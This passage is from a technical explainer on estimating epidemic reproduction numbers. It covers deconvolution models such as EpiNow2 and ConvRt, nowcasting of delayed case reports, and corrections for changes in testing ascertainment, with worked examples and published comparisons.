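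The weak point is the smoothing before deconvolution, which blurs sudden changes. Scire and colleagues advise against smoothing when the data is not very noisy. The blurring matters for the debate over the lockdowns of spring 2020, which some critics called unnecessary, arguing that R had fallen below 1 before the strictest measures began. Huisman and colleagues found that R was significantly above 1 before the lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries. The estimate fell below 1 four days after the lockdown in Austria and five days after it in Switzerland, but they could not rule out that R had actually fallen below 1 before the lockdown in both countries. In Germany the estimate fell below 1 four days before the lockdown, but this result depended on whether they used dates of symptoms or of case reports.

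### EpiNow2 and latent infections

A model can instead work forwards from R to the reports. It starts with a candidate curve of R, calculates the infections that curve would produce and the reports that would follow, and compares the calculated reports with the actual ones. The infections are latent, meaning that they exist only inside the model. The best-known software of this kind is EpiNow2, and *Model definition*, part of its documentation, describes the components.

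The first component is a prior on R. The model describes the daily changes in the logarithm of R with a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves in which nearby days have similar values. A parameter called the length scale sets how quickly this similarity fades. The prior keeps the estimate of R from following noise in the data, and it largely determines the estimate near the present, where the data provides little information. By default, the estimate there stays close to the last value that the data supports well. Another setting makes it drift back towards an average level.

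The second component is the renewal equation, which turns the curve of R into daily infections. It needs earlier infections to start from, so the model assumes steady exponential growth or decline before the first report, for a period equal to the mean delay. The user also has to supply a generation interval, because the software otherwise sets it to exactly one day, and the resulting "R" is then only the factor by which infections grow each day.

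The third component is the delay convolution:

$$D_t = \alpha\,(m_0 I_t + m_1 I_{t-1} + m_2 I_{t-2} + \dots)$$

Here D is the expected number of reports, m is the delay distribution and α is the ascertainment, which the software sets to one by default. The equation applies the blur forward, from infections to reports. In the example, 100 infections on day 10 would give 50 reports on each of the two correct days. The model then adjusts for weekday patterns and for reports still to come, and allows the counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution would.

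EpiNow2 fits the model by drawing thousands of possible curves, favouring those that agree with both the reports and the prior. Uncertainty about the delays and the generation interval can carry through to R in the same calculation, whereas the two-step pipeline has to add its uncertainty separately. The model would not recover the example perfectly, because having all infections on a single day would require R to rise sharply and fall again overnight, which the prior makes very unlikely.

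The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used EpiNow2 from 2022 to 2026 to estimate R for each state from emergency department visits. According to the earlier version of CDC's *Behind the Model*, the agency mostly kept the default priors, but used a narrower prior for the initial R, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In a few runs out of thousands, it also increased the typical length scale from 21 to 30 days to get the software to converge.

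The main practical problems with *EpiNow2* are convergence and speed. In 2026 epiforecasts, the group behind the package, changed how a development version samples the default prior because some runs had been getting stuck. The package has faster settings, including one based on back-calculation, but according to its documentation they generally give coarser estimates or perform worse in real time.

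### A faster alternative

ConvRt, the method with extra smoothing at the end of the curve, keeps the renewal equation and the delay convolution but drops the Bayesian prior. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski published the details in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* in July 2026.

Fitting R and infections together is hard because the model multiplies one unknown by the other, so ConvRt fits infections first and then R. It finds a smooth curve of infections that fits the reports, with a penalty for curvature. It then calculates Λ from these infections, holds Λ fixed, and finds the smooth curve of R that best fits the actual reports, allowing for the delay between infection and report. The Swiss pipeline instead estimates R from its reconstructed infections, treating them as data.

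Few recent infections have led to reports yet, so an unconstrained curve would swing wildly near the present. ConvRt limits this by making R follow a straight line at the very end and by adding a penalty on daily changes in R that grows towards the last day. Its weight is inversely proportional to the share of infections that have had time to show up in reports. If only 5% of a day's infections would have shown up by now, a change in R on that day is penalized 20 times as heavily as the same change in the distant past. The software sets the penalty's overall strength by testing how well different values would have predicted each of the last seven days.

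On six simulated datasets analysed after the fact, ConvRt's average error was 24% to 68% lower than EpiNow2's on three, about 15% to 17% lower on two, and practically the same on the last. Goldwasser and colleagues write that it was at least 20% lower on five of the six, but their figures show this for only three. ConvRt took one to three seconds per dataset, and EpiNow2 took between 36 minutes and more than two hours.

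Infections are harder to estimate accurately in real time than in retrospect. To test real-time accuracy, Goldwasser and colleagues cut off two simulated influenza seasons at 18 successive weeks and scored the estimates for the last seven days before each cutoff.

| Method | Average error, variable R | Average error, smooth R | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvRt | 0.041 | 0.025 | 2 to 3 seconds |
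| EpiNow2 | 0.043 | 0.021 | about 21 minutes |
| estimateR | 0.072 | 0.042 | about 1 second |
| EpiEstim, no correction for delay | 0.072 | 0.037 | under 1 second |

ConvRt and EpiNow2 were about equally accurate, though the share of intervals containing the true R was closer to the intended level for ConvRt. Surprisingly, estimateR was no better than EpiEstim with no correction, but its error was less than half of EpiEstim's when both were applied to complete seasons. Deconvolution is evidently much more useful for reconstructing the past than for estimating R in the most recent week, for which most of the relevant reports don't exist yet.

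The end of the curve also depends heavily on the penalty. In US influenza data for 31 December 2023, a strong penalty hid a sharp decline in R almost entirely, while a weak one could exaggerate it badly. With the automatic setting, ConvRt estimated R at 1.0 and EpiNow2 at 1.1. Later estimates using the full season's data put it at about 0.9. ConvRt is fast enough for an analyst to try many penalties and check whether the estimates of R all fall on the same side of 1.

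These tests used final counts, so they didn't cover incomplete recent reports, which ConvRt needs a separate nowcast to handle. ConvRt also smooths over sudden jumps. Goldwasser and colleagues could fix this by adding a step on the day of an intervention, but that requires knowing the day in advance. The calculation treats the delays, the generation interval and the reconstructed infections as exact, so its uncertainty intervals may be too narrow.

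### When a simple shift is good enough

Gostic and colleagues compared shifting, random subtraction and deconvolution on simulated cases and deaths, using the correct delays. Deconvolution recovered the peaks and valleys of the infection curve best, and random subtraction did worst. Shifting still recovered both infections and R reasonably well from cases, whose delays were fairly short, but recovered neither from deaths, whose delays are longer and more variable. Deaths also don't reflect the most recent weeks of transmission, so they are a poor basis for a current estimate even if the records are excellent.

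Shifting reports back by the mean delay is safer when infections grow steadily. If infections rise by 10% a day, reports also rise by 10% a day whatever the delays are, because each day's reports combine earlier infections in the same proportions. R calculated from the reports is then correct and only needs an earlier date. When R changes, the spread of the delays blurs the change, and the error is greatest when the change is quick compared with that spread. A shift is therefore adequate for following a slow seasonal epidemic through cases if the mean delay is well known, but it is a poor way to find out whether R fell before or after a lockdown.

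CDC has gone back to estimating infection dates by shifting the curve of emergency department visits. Its new model, in use as of June 2026 and described in the current version of *Behind the Model*, fits smooth trends to visits in all local areas of a state together. It forecasts visits for the next two weeks, then moves the whole curve back by the mean delay from infection to visit, which is about 5 days for influenza and 8 for COVID-19. Today's R for influenza therefore depends on a forecast of visits about five days from now. CDC replaced EpiNow2 because it handled each state separately, was too slow to extend to hundreds of smaller areas, and gave less stable estimates where counts were low.

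In the 2024–2025 season, the new model predicted visits one week ahead at least as well as EpiNow2. But a model can forecast visits well and still get the date of a change in R wrong. This risk is probably small for seasonal influenza, where R changes gradually and the time from first symptoms to an emergency visit has a standard deviation of 2.9 days. For COVID-19 the standard deviation is 6.3 days, so a sudden change in transmission, such as one caused by a new variant, would look more gradual than it was.

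## Filling in cases that have not yet been reported

The tests of ConvRt used final counts, but an analyst estimating R today has to work with recent days whose reports are still coming in. Reporting delays tend to follow a similar pattern over time, and nowcasts rely on this. If a fifth of last week's cases reached the database on the day the person fell ill, the same is probably true of today's cases.

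### The reporting triangle

The analyst first sorts cases by the day symptoms began and the number of days until the report arrived. In the table, today is Thursday, the epidemic is growing, and every report arrives within three days.

| First symptoms | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 26 | 52 | 39 | 13 | 130 |
| Sunday | 28 | 56 | 42 | 14 | 140 |
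| Monday | 30 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 150 |
| Tuesday | 32 | 64 | 48 | | 144 |
| Wednesday | 36 | 72 | | | 108 |
| Thursday | 40 | | | | 40 |

Analysts call this table a reporting triangle, after the shape of the entries for recent days. Actuaries use the chain ladder method on such tables to estimate insurance claims that have not come in yet. McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to epidemics in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*.

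In the complete rows, 20% of reports arrive on the same day, 60% by the next day and 90% by the day after that. Dividing Thursday's 40 cases by 0.2 gives an estimate of 200. Dividing Wednesday's 108 by 0.6 gives 180, and dividing Tuesday's 144 by 0.9 gives 160.

Chance alone makes the estimate for Thursday quite uncertain. If there are 200 cases and each has a 20% chance of being reported the same day, the number of same-day reports has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 5.7. We estimate total cases by dividing same-day reports by 0.2, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 28 cases.

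The next table shows how the missing reports affect the estimates of R, using the same weights as before (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). The estimates are dated by when symptoms began, so they describe transmission about one incubation period earlier.

| Day | R from raw counts | R from corrected counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Wednesday | 0.74 | 1.18 |
| Thursday | 0.31 | 1.19 |

Raw counts make R look too low in both growing and shrinking epidemics. In a shrinking epidemic, the analyst would still correctly conclude that R is below one, but in a growing epidemic, the analyst would miss the growth completely.

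The correction depends on accurate estimates of reporting delays. If laboratories have become faster and 25% of cases are now reported the same day instead of 20%, Thursday's 40 reports mean 160 cases instead of 200, and R is 0.95 instead of 1.19. A larger epidemic would reduce the error from chance but not the error from using outdated delays.

*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that applies the simple correction. To measure uncertainty, the package repeats the nowcast for past dates, using only the reports available at the time, and checks how far off each one was. For COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany, its 95% intervals contained the final count 96% of the time.

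### A Bayesian nowcast

The simple correction treats each day separately, although today's cases are usually similar in number to yesterday's. A Bayesian nowcast uses this too. It models every entry in the triangle as

$$n_{t,d} \sim \text{Poisson}(\mu_t\, p_{t,d})$$

where n is the number of people who fell ill on day t and whose reports arrived d days later, μ is the expected number of cases for day t, and p is the share of them that arrive after d days.

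The model needs a prior for how μ changes from day to day. A common choice is a random walk, where today's cases equal yesterday's plus or minus some random variation. If the typical variation is 10% and there were 180 cases on Wednesday, the prior for Thursday is 180 with a standard deviation of 18. The estimate from Thursday's reports alone is 200, with a standard deviation of about 30. Weighting the two by their precision gives about 185, so Wednesday's count affects the result more than Thursday's reports do.

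The delays can change as well. *Nowcasting the COVID-19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) lets them vary over time and by weekday. Such models often use the chance that a case still unreported yesterday is reported today. Of every 100 cases in the triangle, 20 are reported on the day of first symptoms, so the chance that day is 20%. The next day, 40 of the remaining 80 are reported, so the chance is 50%. It is 75% the day after. If the odds of a report are 80% lower on Sundays, a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) falls to 17% (odds of 0.2 to 1). The model then assigns more of the missing cases to Monday, so its estimate of new cases doesn't fall just because few reports arrive on Sunday.

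Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Many models therefore use a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is the mean plus the mean squared divided by a constant, φ. With a mean of 200 and a φ of 20, the standard deviation is 47, compared with 14 for a Poisson distribution.

This choice mattered a great deal in New York City in spring 2020, according to *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* (Greene, McGough and colleagues, 2021). The health department had used a Poisson model fitted to the last three weeks of data, and its 95% intervals contained the final count on only 16% of days. Switching to a negative binomial model and two weeks of data raised this to 81% and reduced the average error from 544 to 306 cases a day. Most of the improvement in the intervals came from changing the distribution, while the shorter history did more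 to reduce the error because delays and testing were changing quickly.

The New York model did not adjust for the day of the week, although fewer people took tests at weekends. For nowcasts made on Mondays, leaving out weekend cases reduced the average error from 336 cases a day to 183, so the city stopped showing nowcasts for weekends.

Another option is a separate nowcast for each weekday, comparing Sundays only with Sundays. Johnson and colleagues scored this with the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and true values that fall outside them (lower is better). Separate nowcasts improved the score by 7% for the German admissions but worsened it by 26% to 51% for norovirus in England. Collecting enough Sundays meant using data from months earlier, when the delays were different. A model with weekday terms can use all the recent data, and one such model scored 35%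 better than the simple correction on the norovirus data.

### Why delays look too short during an outbreak

The shares in the example came from complete rows. Averaging the delays of all 712 cases reported so far would use more data but underestimate the typical delay. Of those cases, 192, or 27%, were reported the same day, while the true share is 20%. People who recently fell ill are in the database only if their cases were reported quickly, and in a growing epidemic many cases are recent.

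With these delays, the estimate for Thursday is 148 cases instead of 200. Correcting the other days in the same way gives an R of 0.97, so the analyst still concludes that a growing epidemic is shrinking.

The remedy is to compare each delay only with delays that could have been observed by now. If a person fell ill on day s and today is day T, a reported delay of d contributes to the likelihood

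$$\frac{g(d)}{G(T-s)}$$

where g(d) is the probability of a delay of d days and G(T − s) is the probability of a delay no longer than the time since the person fell ill. For Wednesday, 36 of the 108 reports arrived the same day. That is a third of the reports that could have arrived by now, which is consistent with true shares of 20% and 40% for the first two days. Thursday's cases contribute nothing, because the only delay anyone could have seen is zero. Maximising the likelihood over all 712 cases recovers the correct shares exactly.

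Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) applied this correction in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* and used the resulting delays in their nowcast. Charniga and colleagues cite simulations in which, without the correction, the estimated mean delay was up to 50% too short when the epidemic grew fast and delays were long.

Grouping cases by the date of report and looking back to first symptoms avoids truncation, but it makes delays look too short in a growing epidemic because more people fell ill recently. An analyst can correct for this using the growth rate. Charniga and colleagues warn against also correcting for truncation, because applying both corrections makes the delays look too long.

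### Separate steps or one model

Many analysts first fill in the missing cases and then estimate R from the completed counts. Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, tested whether it is better to do both in a single model. They compared three approaches:

- The direct approach uses counts by date of report, which are not truncated, and a model with latent infections similar to EpiNow2. It takes the delays seen so far at face value.
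- The stepwise approach uses counts by date of first symptoms. It fills in the missing cases with a random walk prior, then estimates R from 50 plausible versions of the completed counts.
- The joint approach also uses dates of first symptoms but replaces the random walk with the renewal equation, so R itself determines how many cases the model expects.

The team simulated 50 epidemics in which R fell from 2 to 0.8, and 50 in which it rose from 1 to 1.4 and then fell to 0.8. They imitated Swiss hospital data, where half of the reports arrived within a week of first symptoms and 80% within two weeks. The delays drifted over time and depended on the weekday. The table gives the weighted interval scores for R in the first scenario, for estimates made at the end of the week in question and two weeks later.

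| Phase | Direct | Stepwise | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.40, then 0.11 | 0.53, then 0.09 | 0.18, then 0.08 |
| Peak | 0.29, then 0.10 | 0.15, then 0.05 | 0.34, then 0.05 |
| After the peak | 0.26, then 0.06 | 0.11, then 0.04 | 0.10, then 0.04 |
| Low transmission | 0.13, then 0.06 | 0.10, then 0.05 | 0.10, then 0.05 |

The direct approach put R much too low in the first scenario because the delays it used were truncated and looked too short, not because it used report dates. Lison and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple version, and a version with properly corrected delays should do better.

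The stepwise approach pulled R towards one because its random walk prior is centred on level cases, which mean an R of one. In the triangle, the prior lowered the estimate for Thursday from 200 to 185, which lowers R from 1.19 to 1.10. The second step cannot separate the flatness added by the prior from flatness in the data. A prior that assumes recent growth will continue removed most of the bias. Replacing the second step with EpiEstim kept the bias and made the intervals too narrow, which worsened the scores by 11% on average. EpiEstim also gave no estimates for the last eight days.

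The joint approach assumes that R, rather than the number of cases, will stay the same. It did far better during growth, with the best score in 90% of simulations. At the peak it did worst, because it assumed that R was still near 2 when R had already fallen. The stepwise approach did well at the peak largely by luck, because it pulls its estimates of R towards one, which happened to be the right direction. Both approaches took more than a week to detect a change in R.

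The test somewhat favoured the joint approach, because the simulated epidemics followed the same renewal equation as the model. The joint approach took an average of 241 seconds per run, compared with 87 for the stepwise approach.

### When the date of first symptoms is missing

Many case records have no date of first symptoms. Leaving these cases out is safe only if their share stays constant, and it often doesn't. Before June 2022, over 90% of records in the English mpox outbreak included the date. As cases grew, questionnaires became optional, and by mid-July only about half of records had it. A curve based only on complete records would have shown too little growth.

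One way to fill in a missing onset date is to subtract a random delay from the report date. This flattens peaks, as it did when analysts used it to reconstruct infections. Drawing the delay from other cases reported on the same day works better. The joint model of Lison and colleagues estimates the share of cases with a missing date and uses the daily number of undated reports as further evidence about how many people fell ill, without guessing individual dates.

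In simulations with 20% to 60% of dates missing, the joint model scored 26% to 78% better than the other two methods on case counts two weeks later. The methods' scores for R did not differ consistently. Missing dates added much less uncertainty than missing reports, so an analyst who only needs R can reasonably use the simpler method of drawing delays from cases reported on the same day.

The team also applied the approaches to 25,831 COVID-19 hospitalisations in Switzerland, a third of which lacked a date of first symptoms. Because nobody knows the true R, they judged early estimates of case counts against later ones. For the most recent week, the joint approach scored 37% to 67% better than the stepwise one in every phase except the peak of the second wave, where the stepwise approach scored 65% better. Estimates of R less than a week old depended mostly on the prior. With the direct approach,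 this lasted two weeks or more.

### Learning from old versions of the data

Health agencies often overwrite yesterday's counts with today's. The old versions are valuable because how a count grows between versions reveals the reporting delays. Bajaj, Thompson and Lambert (2025), in *A renewal-equation approach to estimating R_t and infectious disease case counts*, developed a method based on these old versions.

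The model uses a binomial distribution for the number of new reports between two versions of the data, based on how many cases are still missing and how likely each is to be reported in that time. The renewal equation links the completed counts to R. The software repeats three steps many times: it estimates R from the current estimate of the counts, then the counts from R and the delays, then the delays from the counts. A high R and a large number of missing cases each make the other more plausible. The analyst chooses in advance the periods during which R is held constant.

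In a simulated epidemic with a mean delay of 10 days between first symptoms and report, the estimates of R were close to those from the true counts, with wider intervals for the most recent period. The team also simulated an Ebola outbreak that appeared to be ending, with no reported cases from the last week. They projected it forward 1,000 times and counted how often there were no cases 50 days later. The outbreak was over in 86% of projections using the reported counts, 71% using the true counts, and 67% using the new method. The new method's figure was lower partly because it allowed for uncertainty about R, which the other two calculations took as known.

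Results on real data were more mixed. For dengue in Puerto Rico, the method overestimated cases during growth, probably because R changed within periods when the model held it constant. For measles in the Netherlands, its intervals for R sometimes did not contain the estimates based on final counts. Measles reports arrived in clumps, possibly because finding one case led health workers to infected contacts, and this violates the model's assumption that reports arrive independently. In both outbreaks, the method's estimates of R were still better than those from raw counts, but Bajaj and colleagues did not compare it with other nowcasts.

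### Forecasting past the end of the data

Deconvolution is unstable near the end of a series, even if reports by date of confirmation are complete. Xiong and colleagues therefore extend the series with a 14-day forecast of cases, deconvolve the longer series and estimate R for the present and the next seven days. The unstable end then falls after the days for which they estimate R.

The forecast is the average prediction of the three models, out of ten, that had the lowest past errors. The models use recent cases, viral loads, weather, air pollution and government policy. Because the forecast is separate from the estimation of R, an analyst can change one without changing the other.

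The team trained the models on COVID-19 cases in Hong Kong from February to May 2022, used June to decide how many to combine, and tested them from July to December. The typical error in R was 0.148, compared with 0.258 from dropping the last seven days and carrying the last remaining estimate forward. The case forecasts were only 10% more accurate than assuming that cases stay constant, so even a modest forecast can improve the estimate of R considerably.

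The intervals were much too narrow, though. The 90% intervals contained R only 74% of the time. The test period also included no growth as fast as that of February 2022, when R exceeded 3.5, and the method assumes no major change in policy during the forecast. The method is therefore promising for tracking a gradual wave, but there is no evidence yet that it would catch a sudden one.

### Backlogs, new systems and holidays

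All these corrections can fail when reports stop following their usual schedule. Suppose a laboratory's computers break down on Thursday and only 20 of the 40 same-day reports arrive. The simple correction then gives 100 cases and an R of 0.60. When the rest arrive on Friday, the estimate for Thursday recovers, but the delays now look longer than normal. If the analyst leaves them in the delay history, later nowcasts will be too high.

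Something similar happened with English norovirus data on 14 January 2024. Reports for the latest two days were unusually low, and every model that Johnson and colleagues compared underestimated the final counts. More complex models did somewhat better than the simple correction, but none could distinguish missing reports from a real fall in illness. Grouping the data by week, as the reporting-delay toolbox *Nowcast-It* does, reduces the effect of reports that arrive in batches but makes the curve less detailed.

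A permanent change in the reporting system is easier to handle if the analyst knows about it. From 30 June 2022, English laboratories took an extra day to process mpox tests. A model trained on earlier data would have underestimated the delay and shown a false fall in cases. Overton and colleagues learned of the change from the people who handled the data, and added a day to all the earlier delays to match the new process. Without such information, a model can estimate the new delays only after enough cases have passed through the new system.

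The effect of holidays on reporting is at least predictable. US case counts dipped clearly around Thanksgiving and New Year during the pandemic, and *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* attributes the dips to health departments closing. For the Swiss data, Lison and colleagues treated public holidays as Sundays. This sensibly adjusts for slower reporting, but it doesn't account for any change in how many people meet, fall ill or seek a test. Nowcasts also can't recover cases that are never recorded, and how many of those there are depends on who gets tested.

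### When to drop the last days instead

Most health agencies still show uncorrected counts or leave out the most recent days, according to Johnson and colleagues. Leaving those days out is safer than showing uncorrected counts, but it discards information. When reporting delays are stable and there are plenty of cases, correcting the counts is usually better, as the Hong Kong comparison suggests.

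Dropping a day makes sense when hardly any of its cases have been reported. If only 10 of a day's 200 cases have been reported, chance alone gives an error of about 60 cases in the estimated total. That could easily move the estimate of R from 1.2 to below one. A prior will make the curve smoother, but the estimate is then mostly a forecast. In Swiss hospital data, the estimates of R for the entire last week were mostly forecasts. Such estimates can still help a hospital plan its beds, but they are not evidence that R has crossed one.

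It is also better to drop days affected by an unexplained backlog or a new reporting system until the delays are clear again. The same applies at the start of an outbreak, when there are too few cases to estimate the delays. Both the stepwise and joint approaches underestimated early hospitalisations in Switzerland, probably for this reason.

An analyst can correct some recent days and leave out others. In the triangle, chance gives an error of 14% for Thursday and 6% for Wednesday, for which 60% of reports are in. Leaving out Thursday and correcting Wednesday gives an R of 1.18, which is one day old but much more reliable than an estimate that includes Thursday.

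## Correcting for changes in testing

All the methods described so far assume that the share of infections recorded stays the same. When wider testing raises that share, these methods attribute the extra cases to transmission.

### How a change in ascertainment distorts R

If a is the ascertainment, the expected number of recorded cases on a given day is a times the number of infections. An analyst who uses cases in place of infections therefore calculates

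$$\frac{a_t I_t}{w_1 a_{t-1} I_{t-1} + w_2 a_{t-2} I_{t-2} + \dots} = R_t \times \frac{a_t}{\bar a_t}$$

Here ā is the average ascertainment of the past infections that make up Λ, weighted by each day's contribution. If ascertainment has been constant, a equals ā and they cancel out, whether the database contains half of all infections or one in a hundred. Gostic and colleagues point out that the interval around the estimate will still be too narrow, because the estimators treat the cases as a complete count.

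Suppose infections have been falling by 6% a day for some time. With the weights from the worked example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), R is 0.90. On day 4, new testing centres open and ascertainment rises from 20% to 30%.

| Day | Infections | Ascertainment | Cases | R from cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 940 | 20% | 188 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 884 | 20% | 177 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 831 | 30% | 249 | 1.35 |
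| 5 | 781 | 30% | 234 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 734 | 30% | 220 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 690 | 30% | 207 | 0.90 |

The estimate jumps to 1.35 because it compares 30% of the new infections with 20% of the old ones. It is correct again on day 7, when all the infections in Λ date from after the change. A seven-day window makes the error smaller, but the error lasts longer. The estimate would stay at about 0.99 from day 6 to day 10 and would not fully return to 0.90 until day 13.

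A gradual expansion of testing causes a smaller error that lasts as long as the expansion does. If ascertainment grows by 5% a day and people infect others five days after their own infection, today's ascertainment is 1.05⁵, or 1.28, times that of the previous generation. The estimate of R is then 28% too high, so a true R of 0.8 is estimated as 1.02. Ascertainment can't exceed 100%, but if it starts at 10%, it could grow at this rate for 47 days.

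When testing breaks down, the estimate of R is too low instead. If the share of infections detected drops from 30% to 20%, a true R of 1.2 looks like 0.8 at first, just when a health agency most needs to know that the epidemic is growing. Using the wrong generation interval still gives an R of one when infections are level, but a change in testing can push the estimate above or below one even then.

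### When US testing expanded

In early 2020, US laboratories could test only a few people, mostly travellers and contacts of known cases. Testing then expanded quickly and unevenly. In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) simulated a population of one million to study how such changes affect estimates of R made with the Wallinga and Teunis method.

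When the share of cases detected rose linearly from 5% to 15% over 40 days, the estimates of R were slightly too high. Abrupt changes of the same size made them temporarily wrong by up to a factor of two. The formula above allows for an error of a factor of three, but the simulated reports took 6.6 days on average to arrive, which spread the jump over many days.

Pitzer and colleagues also looked at positivity, the share of tests that are positive. Positivity changed when the share of cases detected changed, but also when laboratories tested more uninfected people, which did not affect the estimate of R. When the average reporting delay doubled, the estimate of R was wrong, but positivity stayed about the same.

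They then estimated R from actual US cases. It started above 4 and was below 2 by 24 March. On 5 April it was below one in 24 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The high early values may partly reflect poor detection at the start. Positivity fell from 20–25% in early March to about 15% in mid-March, then slowly rose. Pitzer and colleagues attribute the fall to growing laboratory capacity, and conclude that their R₀ estimate of 3.45 should be unbiased.

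That conclusion is doubtful because, in the simulations, laboratories could test more people without finding a larger share of infections. Extra tests usually find some infections that would have been missed, so positivity falls while the share of infections detected rises. The later rise in positivity is also ambiguous. Either the states were detecting a growing share of infections, which would make the estimate of R too high, or they were short of tests and saving them for the people most likely to be infected.

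The records of negative tests were also unreliable. In California, the number of negative tests reported rose more than eightfold on 13 March and fourfold on 4 April, with no matching rise in confirmed cases. Positivity can therefore show that something about testing has changed, but is a poor basis for estimating the size of the error.

### Adjusting for the number of tests

The most direct remedy is to include the number of tests in the model. *Incorporating testing volume into estimation of effective reproduction number dynamics* (Goldstein, Wakefield and Minin, 2022) assumes that ascertainment is proportional to the number of tests. If tests had risen by 50% on day 4 of the example, its model would predict 50% more cases from the same infections, and the false jump in R would disappear.

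The assumption fails if the extra tests go to people unlikely to be infected, such as travellers who need a certificate. Suppose tests rise by 50% but ascertainment rises by only 10%. The adjusted estimate is then the true R multiplied by 1.1/1.5, so a true R of 1.2 is estimated as 0.88. Without the adjustment, the estimate would be 1.32, which is too high but correctly above one.

Goldstein and colleagues tested the model on simulated epidemics in which the number of tests either stayed roughly constant or rose. In one example from each of their three scenarios, the model's 95% intervals contained the true R in all 16 weeks, while EpiEstim's contained it in only 6 to 9. The simulated cases depended on the number of tests in exactly the way the model assumes, so this comparison doesn't show how well the adjustment works in practice. EpiEstim did badly even when testing was roughly constant,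 so some of its errors must have come from noise in the case counts.

In all fifteen California counties studied, the model with tests estimated that R fell below one earlier in autumn 2021 than a similar model without them did. Nobody knows which model was right, and the two also differed in other ways.

Incomplete counts of cases and tests for recent days do not bias the method's estimate of R, as long as positive and negative results arrive equally fast.

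### Hospital admissions and deaths

People with severe illness usually go to hospital whether or not a local testing centre is open. Estimates based on admissions or deaths therefore depend less on the supply of tests, but they assume that the share of infections leading to admission or death stays constant. Vaccination, a milder variant, a shortage of beds or a shift in the age of those infected would change that share.

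Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, ran EpiNow2 separately on positive tests, admissions and deaths in England from March to August 2020. In the North East and Yorkshire, R fell below one on 1 April based on admissions and on 22 April based on positive tests. The three-week gap is uncertain, because the 90% interval for the later date ran from 1 to 25 April, but positive tests also gave the latest date in nearly every other region. Testing was then expanding from hospitals to the community, and many of the early tests went to health workers, who may have been infecting each other while transmission elsewhere was falling.

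A second gap opened in the summer, when R based on positive tests averaged 14% higher than R based on deaths for 78 days from 23 May. From late March to late August, the share of positive tests from people under 50 rose from 24% to 77%. Part of this shift came from testing people with milder illness, but infections were probably also spreading faster among the young, few of whom end up in hospital. If so, the estimate from positive tests reflected real growth that admissions and deaths missed.

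Vaccination later had a similar effect. Sherratt and colleagues found that R estimated from deaths was consistently lower than R estimated from cases or admissions, because new infections were less likely to be fatal than earlier ones. Anyone relying only on deaths would have thought transmission was falling faster than it was.

### Random surveys and antibody tests

A health agency can avoid bias from who seeks a test by choosing people to test at random. The REACT study in England invited a random sample of people from the National Health Service patient register, whether or not they had symptoms. Its estimates could still be biased if the people who took part differed from those who declined, so the study weighted the responses to try to correct for this.

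The main drawback is the cost of testing so many uninfected people. In a district where 1% of people are infected, 500 random tests find about five infections, far too few for a useful local estimate of R. Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, therefore used the survey to correct the much larger number of ordinary tests. Their bias parameter, δ, compares the odds that an infected and an uninfected person get tested:

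$$\delta = \log\frac{\text{odds}(\text{tested} \mid \text{infected})}{\text{odds}(\text{tested} \mid \text{not infected})}$$

A δ of 3 means the odds of taking a test are about 20 times higher for infected people. If 1% of the population is infected and 1% of uninfected people take a test, about 17% of infected people do, and positivity is about 15%. An analyst who knows δ can reverse this calculation to get from a positivity of 15% to a prevalence of 1%.

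Nicholson and colleagues estimated δ for each of nine English regions, applied it to the districts within them, and fed the corrected prevalence into an SIR model to estimate R. The corrected estimates agreed well with REACT results that the team had held back, and were more precise than the survey's local figures. The method's weak point is its assumption that districts in a region have a similar δ, which would be false if a campaign tested everyone in one town during an outbreak.

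The UK's Office for National Statistics ran another random survey. McCabe, Danelian and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom* as a way to keep estimating R after the country scaled down its other surveillance.

Surveys of antibodies in the blood show how many people have ever been infected, if the antibodies last and the test detects them reliably. This total is little help in estimating R today, but comparing it with recorded cases shows how the share of infections recorded has changed. In *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, Irons and Raftery (2021) combined virus and antibody tests of randomly selected people with other data from Indiana. They estimated that the state had had 14.7 infections for every confirmed case by 1 May 2020, and 2.3 by 7 March 2021.

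The speed of a change in ascertainment affects estimates of R more than its size does. If ascertainment rose sevenfold at a steady pace over ten months, it would grow by about 0.65% a day. With a five-day generation interval, the estimate of R would be only about 3% too high. The error would be much larger if most of the improvement happened within a week or two.

### Wastewater

Infected people shed genetic material from the virus into sewers even if they never take a test. Its concentration in wastewater depends on how many people are infected, how much each sheds and how much the rain dilutes it. To estimate R from these data, an analyst has to assume that average shedding per infection stays constant. It is also preferable to have daily flow measurements to correct for dilution.

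The best recent study of real-time performance is a Swiss one, *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater* (Lison, McLeod and colleagues, 2026). It presents EpiSewer, which works forwards from R to infections, shedding and measured concentrations in wastewater, much as EpiNow2 works forwards to case reports. The team used EpiSewer over three winters to track COVID-19, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) at 6 to 14 treatment plants.

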